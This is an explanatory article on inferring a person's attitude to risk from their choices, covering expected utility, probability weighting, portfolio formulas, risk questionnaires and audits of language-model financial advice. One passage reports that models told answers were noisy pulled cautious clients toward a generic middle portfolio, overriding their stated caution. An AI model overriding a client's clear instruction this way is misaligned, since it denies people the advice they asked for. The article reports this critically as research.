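# Inferring a person's attitude to risk from their choices, and what happens when a machine gets it wrong

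## What is an attitude to risk?

A person's attitude to risk is how they trade a higher average outcome against a wider or worse spread of outcomes, given the probabilities they believe. It shows in whether they insure a phone, how much of their pension they keep in shares and how early they leave for the airport. Economists have had formal measures of it since the 1960s, and philosophers argue over what those measures capture. It also matters in computer science, because software that books, buys or invests for someone takes risks on that person's behalf. Such software needs a figure for the person's attitude to risk, but few people could state one, so researchers in economics and machine learning have done much work on inferring it from people's choices.

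A risky choice depends on what a person values, what they believe, and their attitude to risk, which is how they treat the spread of possible results. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a buzzing restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one that does. Both think they have about a one-half chance of getting a table at the first, and both are certain of a table at the second. Nate chooses the first and Kate chooses the second. Since their values and beliefs agree, they must differ in their attitude to risk. An AI assistant that knew only their values and beliefs would recommend the same restaurant to both, which would be wrong for one of them.

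An economist might object that Kate must value the restaurants differently after all, perhaps because she values reliability. This objection comes from the standard theory of choice, which does not treat attitude to risk as a separate factor.

### Expected utility and the coefficient γ

In expected utility theory a person has a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome. The worth of a gamble is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

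EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person prefers whichever option has the higher total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising such a sum. The theorem also provides a way to measure utility, which Stefánsson illustrates with fruit in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and can have either a banana for certain or a lottery between an apple and a citrus fruit. If they are indifferent when the chance of the apple is 75%, the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from that of the citrus fruit to that of the apple. Much of the philosophical dispute starts from the fact that these numbers are derived from choices between gambles.

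A person is risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Under expected utility, this happens when their utility function u is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Such a person loses more utility in falling from $100,000 to $50,000 than they gain in rising from $100,000 to $150,000, so they would rather keep $100,000 than take an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they find as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average minus its certainty equivalent, which is the most they would give up to avoid the risk.

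Measuring how strongly utility curves takes some care, because the scale of u is arbitrary. Doubling every number, or adding ten to it, leaves every choice the same, much as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather the same. John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow got round this in the 1960s by dividing the curvature of u by its slope, as HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* explains. Multiplying by wealth x then gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

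γ = −x · u″(x) / u′(x)

A person with the same γ at every level of wealth has the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ is 1. A person with a γ of zero is risk neutral, and a higher γ means more caution. At γ = 3, an extra dollar is worth 27 times as much to a person when they have $50,000 as when they have $150,000.

Consider an even chance of ending with $50,000 or with $150,000. The average is $100,000, and at γ = 0, where u is a straight line, that is also the certainty equivalent. At γ = 1 the person averages logarithms, which gives the square root of 50,000 × 150,000, or about $86,600. At γ = 3 utility is −1/(2x²), so the certainty equivalent x has to satisfy

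1/x² = ½ (1/50,000² + 1/150,000²)

and x comes to about $67,100. All three people know that the chance is even. They differ only in the curve.

Curvature has almost no effect when the stakes are small. Someone with $100,000 and a γ of 3 would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but many people would refuse it. The formula predicts a refusal only when γ reaches about 90, and a person with that γ would value the gamble between $50,000 and $150,000 at only about $50,400. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example that an expected utility maximiser who turns down the $100-or-$110 bet at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

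In an example from Rabin, quoted by Stefánsson, a person refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 solely because of diminishing utility. They must then value the eleventh dollar above their present wealth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth-to-last dollar they already own. If they would also refuse the bet when $21 richer, the discount applies a second time. If they would keep refusing it with each further $21, they must value the 880th extra dollar at most 1/2,000 as much as the last dollar they own. Nobody's valuation of money falls that fast, so something other than diminishing utility must explain many refusals of small bets.

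### Caution as a weighting of probabilities

A rival family of theories puts some or all of the caution into the weights. In a rank-dependent theory, a kind that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the person lines up the outcomes from worst to best. They count the worst in full, since they will get at least that much, and then add each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, and p for the probability of the better one,

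value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) equals p, this reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, improvements that occur only in the better cases get less weight than their probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version called risk-weighted expected utility, in which r expresses how much a person cares about the better cases relative to the worse ones.

Suppose that a person's utility is a straight line and r(p) = p². The gamble between $50,000 and $150,000 is then worth 50,000 + ¼ × 100,000, or $75,000, to them. An expected utility maximiser with γ = 2 would value it at exactly the same amount, so we cannot distinguish the two people by this one price. We could distinguish them by the prices they put on gambles with smaller stakes.

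| Source of the caution | Even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 | Even chance of $90,000 or $110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility, γ = 1 | $86,600 | $99,500 |
| Curved utility, γ = 2 | $75,000 | $99,000 |
| Curved utility, γ = 3 | $67,100 | $98,500 |
| Straight utility, r(p) = p² | $75,000 | $95,000 |

The person in the bottom row refuses the bet to lose $100 or gain $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000. Rabin's absurd conclusion therefore doesn't follow for this person.

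A weight of this kind is different from a belief. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both value money linearly and both know that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that yields a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay only 10 cents. Bob's weight for a probability of one half, r(½), is 0.1. An observer who mistook that weight for his probability of heads would wrongly conclude that he thinks the coin is biased.

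Weighting also accounts for a pattern of choice that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 and that no utility function can produce. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), while the first implies the reverse. Both choices follow if r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of money.

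Psychologists arrived at probability weighting through experiments. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, found that people underweight outcomes that are merely probable compared with outcomes that are certain. Their theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, whereas expected utility normally uses total wealth. It also gives losses more weight than equal gains. A later version, in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), ranks outcomes as Quiggin did and allows different weighting functions for gains and losses. The theory fits a fourfold pattern in their data. When probabilities are small, people seek risk over gains and avoid it over losses, and when probabilities are high, they avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. On this account the same person can buy both a lottery ticket and house insurance,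 so they can't be described simply as cautious or bold.

### Does curved utility describe an attitude to risk at all?

Many philosophers think a person's utility curve describes how much they want more of something, not how they feel about taking chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy each of several cups equally but is reluctant to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so expected utility theory has to assign them the same concave curve. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) retell a related story by Bengt Hansson in *What Is Risk Aversion?* A professional gambler refuses to exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of no copies or three. A decision analyst calls him risk averse. The gambler disagrees,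 saying that he has trained himself to be risk neutral and simply has no use for a second and third copy.

Economists have traditionally replied that utility is only a way of representing choices. If two people make the same choices, the same curve describes both, whatever their reasons. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that people often want a theory to explain choices as well as describe them, and that anyone who recommends an option because it has the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist before the choice. Their second point matters a great deal for a machine that acts for someone, because it will face gambles that person has never considered aloud. A machine that has seen a client price the large gamble at $75,000 might infer that γ = 2. If the client's caution actually comes from the weights, the machine will overvalue the small gamble by $4,000.

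A separate risk function may not be the right repair. Stefánsson and Bradley object that it makes attitudes to risk entirely separate from desires, when disliking a risk looks very much like a desire. They propose that people have desires about chances, so a 50% chance of $100 need not be worth half as much to someone as $100 for certain. Other defenders of expected utility describe the outcomes more finely. They count ending with nothing after passing up a certain million as "nothing, plus regret", which makes the Allais choices consistent. But with enough redescription any choice becomes consistent, and the theory rules nothing out. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) find both expected utility and Buchak's alternative inadequate.

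The dispute is still open, and it is partly about which kinds of caution are rational, which is a separate question from what a given person's caution consists of. Applied work has mostly kept to the utility curve. In *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) urge economists to develop the alternatives, which share the basic intuition of risk aversion and make some further predictions that data seem to support, but they grant that the alternatives are imperfect too. The coefficient γ is still the standard measure, and it is a reasonable place to start as long as nobody mistakes it for a person's whole attitude to risk.

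### Choices that unfold over time

A machine often observes a person making a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes it as the framework that economics and machine learning share. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward R for each action in each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person tries to maximise the expected value of R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ + …. Because this is an ordinary average, the model has no separate term for caution, which has to be represented in the shape of the reward function, as it is in the shape of the utility function in expected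 utility theory.

A policy specifies the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. Under the best policy, a person takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, which can mean accepting a poor result now for a better position later. In theory, one action in each situation is nearly always strictly best. Real people's choices vary even in the same situation, and economists commonly explain this by supposing that the person sees something the observer does not.

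Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from the actions they take over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the computer finds a good policy by trial and error. That works for chess, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to write down the reward for cleaning a table. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced methods for learning a reward from demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Unlike a copy of the drivers' policy, an inferred reward can also guide choices on roads they never took, though several different rewards may fit the same driving equally well.

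### An investor's share in stocks

The simplest decision that contains all of these parts is how to divide savings between stocks and a safe asset. Let w be the share of wealth in stocks. Let μ be their expected excess return, the amount by which they beat the safe asset in an average year, and let σ be their volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return. The investor values a share w at

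V(w) = wμ − (γ/2)σ²w²

The first term is the average gain. The second is a deduction for the spread, and it grows with the square of the share, so doubling the share doubles the gain and quadruples the deduction. V is a certainty equivalent expressed as a return. It is the sure yearly return above the safe rate that the investor finds as good as the portfolio.

To find the best share, set the slope of V to zero. The slope is μ − γσ²w, which gives

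w* = μ / (γσ²)

With μ = 6%, σ = 20% and γ = 3, the best share is 0.06 / (3 × 0.04), or 50%, which gives a V of 1.5% a year. An investor with γ = 2 would hold 75%, and one with γ = 6 would hold 25%.

The rule goes back to Merton's *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (1969), which showed that an investor with constant relative risk aversion who can adjust the portfolio continuously should hold the same share in stocks at any age and any level of wealth. (The coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 minus Merton's γ.) Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* derives V from the power utility function, using lognormal stock returns and an approximation with a small error. The derivation assumes an investor with no wages and no risk apart from the stocks, such as a retiree whose health costs are certain.

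In terms of a Markov decision process, the investor's wealth is the state, the share w is the action, the behaviour of stock returns determines the transition probabilities, and "keep half in stocks" is the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning then amounts to solving the formula for γ, which gives γ = μ / (w*σ²). An observer who sees the investor keep 50% in stocks, and takes μ to be 6% and σ to be 20%, infers that γ is 3.

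The observer needs the whole formula to infer γ. If volatility rises to 30%, the same investor cuts the share in stocks to about 22%, and the yearly swings of the total portfolio shrink from 10% to under 7%. An observer who looked only at those swings would conclude that the investor had become more cautious, even though γ has not changed. The observer also can't always rely on their own estimates of μ and σ, because an investor who expects lower returns from stocks than the observer does can hold the same 50% with a lower γ.

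## Why not simply ask people how much risk they will take?

An observer can use the portfolio formula to calculate an investor's γ only if they know what the investor expects from stocks. It would be simpler to ask investors how much risk they will take. Financial firms do this every day because regulators require advice to suit the client, which in practice means basing it on what clients say about their goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. Clients can answer in seconds, and nobody has to watch them for years first. But people's answers change, and asking the same person in two different ways can give quite different results.

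### Ratings, questionnaires and lottery lists

The shortest method, which researchers often use, is to have people rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. The Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve interviews households about their money, instead offers four statements, ranging from refusing all financial risk to taking substantial risks for substantial returns.

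Questionnaires combine several items into one score. One widely used scale has 13 items. In an example given by Wang, Li and Chen (2025) in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, a game-show contestant can take $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. Choosing the cash scores 1 point, and choosing the 5% chance scores 4. The total ranks people from cautious to bold, but it cannot be converted into a value of γ. Such scores can also reflect things other than attitude to risk. The broker Charles Schwab's questionnaire, which Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave to three AI models in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, counts knowledge of investing and past investments towards risk tolerance, so two people with the same attitude can get different scores.

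A list of lotteries does yield a γ. The best-known list comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) and has ten rows. In each row, the person picks one of two lotteries. The safer lottery always pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. Only the chance of the higher prize changes, from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Most people start with the safer lottery and switch to the riskier one further down, and more cautious people switch later.

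In the sixth row the chance of the higher prize is 60%. The safer lottery then pays $1.84 on average and the riskier one $2.35, so a risk neutral person takes the riskier one. For someone with a γ of 0.5, utility is the square root of the prize, give or take a constant factor, and the comparison is

safer: 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.354

riskier: 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.304

This person stays with the safer lottery. In the seventh row the sums are 1.369 for the safer lottery and 1.468 for the riskier one, so the person switches to the riskier lottery there, after six safe choices. Holt and Laury infer from six safe choices that a person's γ lies between 0.41 and 0.68. From four safe choices, the number a risk neutral person would make, they infer a γ between −0.15 and 0.15.

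These figures treat the prize as if it were all the money the person had. If x stood for total wealth, as it does in the portfolio formula, someone with $100,000 would need a γ of about 30,000 to choose the safer lottery in the sixth row. This is Rabin's problem with small stakes again, so we can't use a γ from a lottery list directly in the portfolio formula.

Offering larger prizes helps only if the money is real. Holt and Laury multiplied all the prizes by 20. When the larger prizes were hypothetical, people chose much as before, and 15% of them made seven or more safe choices, compared with 17% at the original stakes. When Holt and Laury actually paid the larger prizes, the share rose to 39%. People who only imagine a large gamble seem to underestimate how cautious they would be. This is a problem for financial questionnaires, which nearly always ask about imaginary sums.

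### How well the answers repeat, agree and predict

A machine needs answers that reflect a person's lasting attitude to risk, not just how they feel at the moment. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that does not come from random error, averaged 0.61 for self-ratings but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lottery choices. This challenges economists who have often preferred tasks with real money because people lose nothing by misreporting their attitudes.

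Self-ratings and tasks are also only weakly related to each other. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin and retested 109 of them six months later. The correlation between first and second results averaged 0.68 for self-ratings and 0.46 for tasks. Between self-ratings and tasks it averaged 0.06, so a person's self-rating barely predicted how they would choose among lotteries. The tasks did not correlate much with one another either, averaging 0.08.

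Such correlations are probably weak mainly because the measures capture different things. A lottery task also tests how well someone handles numbers, and its rigid format may leave little room for their usual habits. A self-rating draws on what people remember of their own lives. Random error would also weaken the correlations, but it does not seem to be the main cause. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

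The evidence suggests that self-ratings predict risky behaviour slightly better than tasks do. In Frey and colleagues' data, self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.13 with risky activities such as smoking and gambling, against 0.03 for tasks. People reported those activities themselves, so part of the correlation may reflect a consistent way of describing oneself. Combining many answers helped more than choosing the best single one. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from all 39 measures. It drew mainly on the self-reports and had a retest correlation of 0.85. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on outcomes that researchers can check against records, such as people's portfolios.

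Someone who gives two different answers may have misread the question once, or may have become more cautious in between. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements from 2,266 people during 2020, whose risk aversion changed from day to day with the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital.

### What a changed answer does to the advice

If an adviser takes one answer at face value, any errors in it affect the portfolio. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this happens when the adviser is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It starts with 3,712 US households in which the same person answered the Survey of Consumer Finances' four-statement question in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different statement, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two answers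 was 0.47. The financial crisis fell between the interviews, but the average answer barely changed, so the crisis did not simply make everyone more cautious. In the Basel and Berlin data, with no crisis and only six months between ratings, about a third of people moved by two points or more on the 0–10 scale.

For the audit, Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 of the households and wrote a profile of each, giving the person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. They then asked seven models from five companies what percentage of the client's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model saw each profile twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with nothing else changed.

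Across all households, the recommended share moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and among those whose answer had changed it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the change. For the investor in the portfolio example, a move of 25 points, from 50% to 75% in stocks, corresponds to a fall in γ from 3 to 2.

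Actual households whose answers differ by one level have stock shares about 10 points apart, other things equal, whereas the models moved their advice by 20 to 28 points per level. Bakshi and colleagues put little weight on this comparison, since households often leave their portfolios alone for years and some of the gap may be good advice. The swings in advice averaged 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 for those 60 and over, partly because younger clients changed their answers more often and partly because the models limited the stock share they advised for older clients, whatever those clients answered.

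Some movement is right, because an answer carries some information about attitude. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of error in tests, gives a way to work out how much:

estimated attitude = prediction from the facts + λ × (answer − prediction from the facts)

Here λ is the weight that the unexpected part of the answer deserves. It depends on the retest correlation, 0.47, and on the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts already predict, 0.21:

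λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the facts suggest level 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate is therefore about 2.3. The models discounted the client's answer far less than this. Five of the seven gave an answer with no note on its reliability practically the same weight as one that the prompt described as very reliable. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. However, the calculation treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as error, and assumes that a model's advice when it is told to trust the answer reflects how it really translates attitude into advice. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than in any retest of a single question that Bakshi and colleagues know of, six models would still overreact by 30 to 50%, and the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would hardly overreact at all.

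Bakshi and colleagues tried to fix this by warning the models that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing shrank by 4 to 9 points for six of the models. But the average stock holding recommended to clients who had said they would take no financial risk rose from 4% to 22%. With the portfolio example's returns, that is like lowering the estimate of γ from about 38 to about 7. For clients at the two boldest levels, the recommended holding fell by 6 to 8 points. The models had given less weight to the answer and more to the client's age, and pulled everyone towards a generic middle portfolio. This overrides a clear instruction from any client whose caution is real, and a single answer can't show which clients those are.

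Asking the client about a changed answer works much better than warning about noisy answers. In a further test with 200 of the households, the model saw the client's previous answer beside a new one that differed by one level. When the model advised at once, it moved the stock share by 33.5 points on average. In the other version, the adviser first asked the client one fixed question about the change. If the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the swing fell to 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly further than it had without the question. The warning cut the swing to 17.8 points, but it also cut the response to a deliberate change by about half.

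This was the best case for a clarifying question. Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question, which an adviser might not think to ask, and scripted unambiguous replies. Real clients may be unsure which of their two answers was the mistake. Even so, the result suggests that it is better to get more information from the client than to trust the client less. Asking several questions and averaging the answers should also help. If three questions each had a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of 0.73. This gain depends on the questions measuring the same thing. When Bakshi and colleagues added three questions about specific investments, the advice became more cautious but no steadier relative to the differences between clients.

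### The client's attitude or the model's own?

In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with professional and lay advisers. The share an adviser recommended for risky assets depended partly on the adviser's own characteristics and portfolio. In a later study by the same researchers, which Bakshi and colleagues cite, a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to the client's stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

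A model that follows the client's stated attitude so closely can neglect the rest of the client's situation. Ross and Lo (2026) found in *One Size Fits None* that models base their allocations almost entirely on willingness to take risk and give little weight to capacity, meaning the income, savings and time that would let a client absorb a loss. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* compares leading models' advice on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries. The advice hardly varied by country and did not depend on the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it, but it did vary by model.

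The model itself therefore influences the answers, and several teams have tried to measure how much. Cho and colleagues put Schwab's seven questions 100 times to each of three models from 2024, telling them to answer as an individual investor. The average risk score was 24.7 for GPT-4o, 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. Scores fell to between 9 and 11 when the models were told to be risk-averse, and rose to between 34 and 39 when they were told to be risk-seeking. Describing the investor as having below-average wealth had nearly the same effect as the word "risk-averse", with scores between 7 and 13. Part of this may come from the questions on knowledge and past investments, but it suggests that a model may treat a poorer client as risk-averse.

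Instructions of this kind control whether a model takes more or less risk better than they control how much more or less. Wang and colleagues gave the 13-item scale to six small open models, which scored between 23 and 28 under a neutral prompt. An aggressive prompt raised one model's score from 22.7 to 44.6, but another's only from 24.9 to 31.4. Further training on choices generated from a specified utility function changed the models' behaviour more reliably, but it takes far more work than adding a sentence to a prompt.

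*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the certainty equivalents of nine models. In one experiment, each model chose between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a sure number of tokens, playing for itself, for a human or for another AI. The model had no information about the human's attitude to risk. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a risk neutral model has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

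| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Caution is reasonable when choosing for an unknown person, since most people are risk averse, but the size of the adjustment varied widely. For a user who says nothing about risk, Kimi K3 would accept less than 8 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol would accept nothing below the average.

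Newer models are closer to risk neutral. On a similar gamble, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more likely to calculate the average payoff and follow it. As evidence, they found that older models came closer to neutral in formats that made the calculation easier, for instance when they could reason before answering. If this is right, a neutral score mostly reflects how a model solves the problem rather than its attitude to risk.

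A neutral score on tokens doesn't carry over to large sums either. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral when the gamble averaged $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the average to avoid the risk. The share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from 10% to 24%. When the choice for a teachers' pension fund was between a certain return of 5.5% and an even chance of 12% or 2%, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk averse.

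Some evidence points to a steadier underlying attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people steer a drone, sort patients by urgency and choose investments. At each step they reported how dangerous the situation was before acting, so the researchers could separate a cautious response to danger from a high estimate of it. Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so some people will differ from every available model.

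Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, judged the advice itself more favourably. They obtained portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preference, home country, views on sustainability, gender and experience. The advice generally suited the investor, and the portfolios' past performance matched that of professionally managed benchmarks. Larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones, and the advice did not discriminate by gender.

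This is compatible with the audit by Bakshi and colleagues. An invented profile states the investor's risk preference as a fact, so a model does well by following it closely. The models in the audit also followed the stated answer closely, so they would probably have passed a test that used such profiles. A real client's answer is less reliable, because the same person might have given a different one in another year. If the client gives no answer, or there is reason to doubt it, the advice depends heavily on the model's default.

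### What choices add, and where they vary

Observed choices have some advantages over answers. They have real consequences, which made a large difference in Holt and Laury's experiment. They also come in amounts, so an observer can calculate γ when a client keeps 50% in stocks, but not when a client reports "average" risk tolerance. Finally, they accumulate without any effort from the client, so a single careless decision counts for less.

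The low reliability of laboratory tasks need not count against them. A task lasts minutes and offers small prizes, whereas a portfolio or an insurance policy can reflect years of decisions. People's reports of how often they take real risks are about as reliable as self-ratings, with an average of 0.60 in Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis, but the figures range from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. How often people take risks also depends on opportunity, since someone without a car has little chance to drive dangerously.

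Risk-taking also varies between areas of life. Alongside the general factor, Frey and colleagues found seven narrower ones, which together accounted for about two fifths of the variation that their model explained. Five concerned risks in health, finance, recreation, traffic and work, and the other two concerned impulsivity and choices among lotteries. A person can take risks when skiing but be cautious with their pension. A machine with ten years of data on someone's investments can therefore infer a good deal about how they invest, but it has much weaker grounds for deciding how early they should leave for the airport.

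## How can a machine recover a utility function from a sequence of decisions?

The portfolio formula turns a stock share into a value of γ in one step, but only because it assumes that γ is the same at every level of wealth. Someone might instead be very cautious until they can pay off their mortgage and bold with any money beyond that. A machine that has watched a person make many decisions could drop the assumption and try to recover the person's whole utility curve. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, call this problem utility learning and give two algorithms for it.

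Their model separates two things that inverse reinforcement learning usually combines. The reward r is what the person gains at each step, such as money. The utility function U applies to the total of those gains, and its curve represents the person's attitude to risk. Over H steps, the person follows the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. If U is a straight line, this is an ordinary Markov decision process without discounting. The machine knows the rewards and the transition probabilities, sees what the person does, and has to find U. It takes for granted that the person believes the same probabilities and plans without mistakes.

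### Why past winnings matter

In a variation on an example from Lazzati and Metelli, with different sums of money, a person has to choose between a safe €50 and a gamble on €150, and may come to the choice with €1,000 already won or with nothing. Suppose that the gamble pays €150 or nothing with equal chances, and that the person's utility is the square root of their total winnings. With nothing in hand, the comparison is

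safe: √50 = 7.07

risky: ½ × √0 + ½ × √150 = 6.12

and with €1,000 in hand it is

safe: √1,050 = 32.40

risky: ½ × √1,000 + ½ × √1,150 = 32.77

The person takes the safe €50 when they have nothing and gambles when they have €1,000, but their utility function is the same in both cases. Between €1,000 and €1,150 the square root is almost a straight line, so they choose the gamble for its higher average payoff.

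Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent this person, because they look for a policy that depends only on the current state and so chooses in the same way whatever happened before. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task in which every plan that ignores past winnings has a utility at least 0.5 below that of the best plan, on a scale from 0 to 4.

A person whose choices do not depend on past winnings may still be risk averse. Someone with exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−ax), dislikes risk but ranks the same gambles in the same order at every level of winnings. An investor with constant relative risk aversion γ also keeps the same share in stocks after a gain, although this puts more dollars at risk. If nothing in a task is random, everyone who prefers more to less will go for the largest total, so a machine can't learn anything about their attitude to risk by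 watching them.

To plan for someone whose choices do depend on past winnings, the machine adds the running total to the state. Being offered the gamble with €0 and being offered it with €1,000 then become two different states, each with its own best action. The machine applies U only to the final totals and works backwards to the start. In the example, arriving at the gamble with nothing has an expected utility of 7.07 and arriving with €1,000 has an expected utility of 32.77, so an earlier action that leads to either with equal chances has an expected utility of 19.92. The machine can compare this with the expected utilities of the other actions available at that earlier point.

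The drawback of this enlarged state is that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli deal with this by rounding each reward to a grid, as one might count winnings to the nearest €10. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute.

### Testing one candidate

With the enlarged state, a machine can test any proposed utility function. It computes the highest expected utility that anyone with this function could achieve in the task, and subtracts the expected utility of what the person actually did:

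gap = best achievable expected utility − expected utility of the observed behaviour

A gap of zero means the person's behaviour was optimal under this function, so the function could be theirs. A large gap means that someone with this function would have lost a lot of utility by behaving as the person did.

Suppose a client keeps a sure $80,000 instead of taking the gamble from the first section, an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000. Since the scale of utility is arbitrary, we can set u to 0 at $50,000 and 1 at $150,000, which gives the gamble an expected utility of 0.5. Each candidate utility function then assigns the sure $80,000 a value between 0 and 1.

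| Candidate | Utility of $80,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, γ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| γ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| γ = 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 0.69 | 0 |

CATY-UL (short for "compatibility for utility learning") carries out this test on recorded behaviour. It applies the candidate function to each of the totals the person ended up with and takes the average. It then estimates the transition probabilities from samples of the environment, works out the best plan on the enlarged state, and computes the gap. If it has records from several environments, it adds up the gaps. It accepts the candidate if the sum is no larger than a user-set tolerance.

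People make mistakes, and with a tolerance of zero, a single mistake could rule out every candidate. But in the client's case, a tolerance of 0.1 would also accept γ = 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, given enough data, CATY-UL very probably classifies correctly every candidate that isn't too close to the tolerance. Halving the width of the uncertain band around the tolerance takes about four times as many demonstrations for a single candidate, and about sixteen times as many to guarantee correct answers for all candidates at once.

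### Finding a candidate that fits

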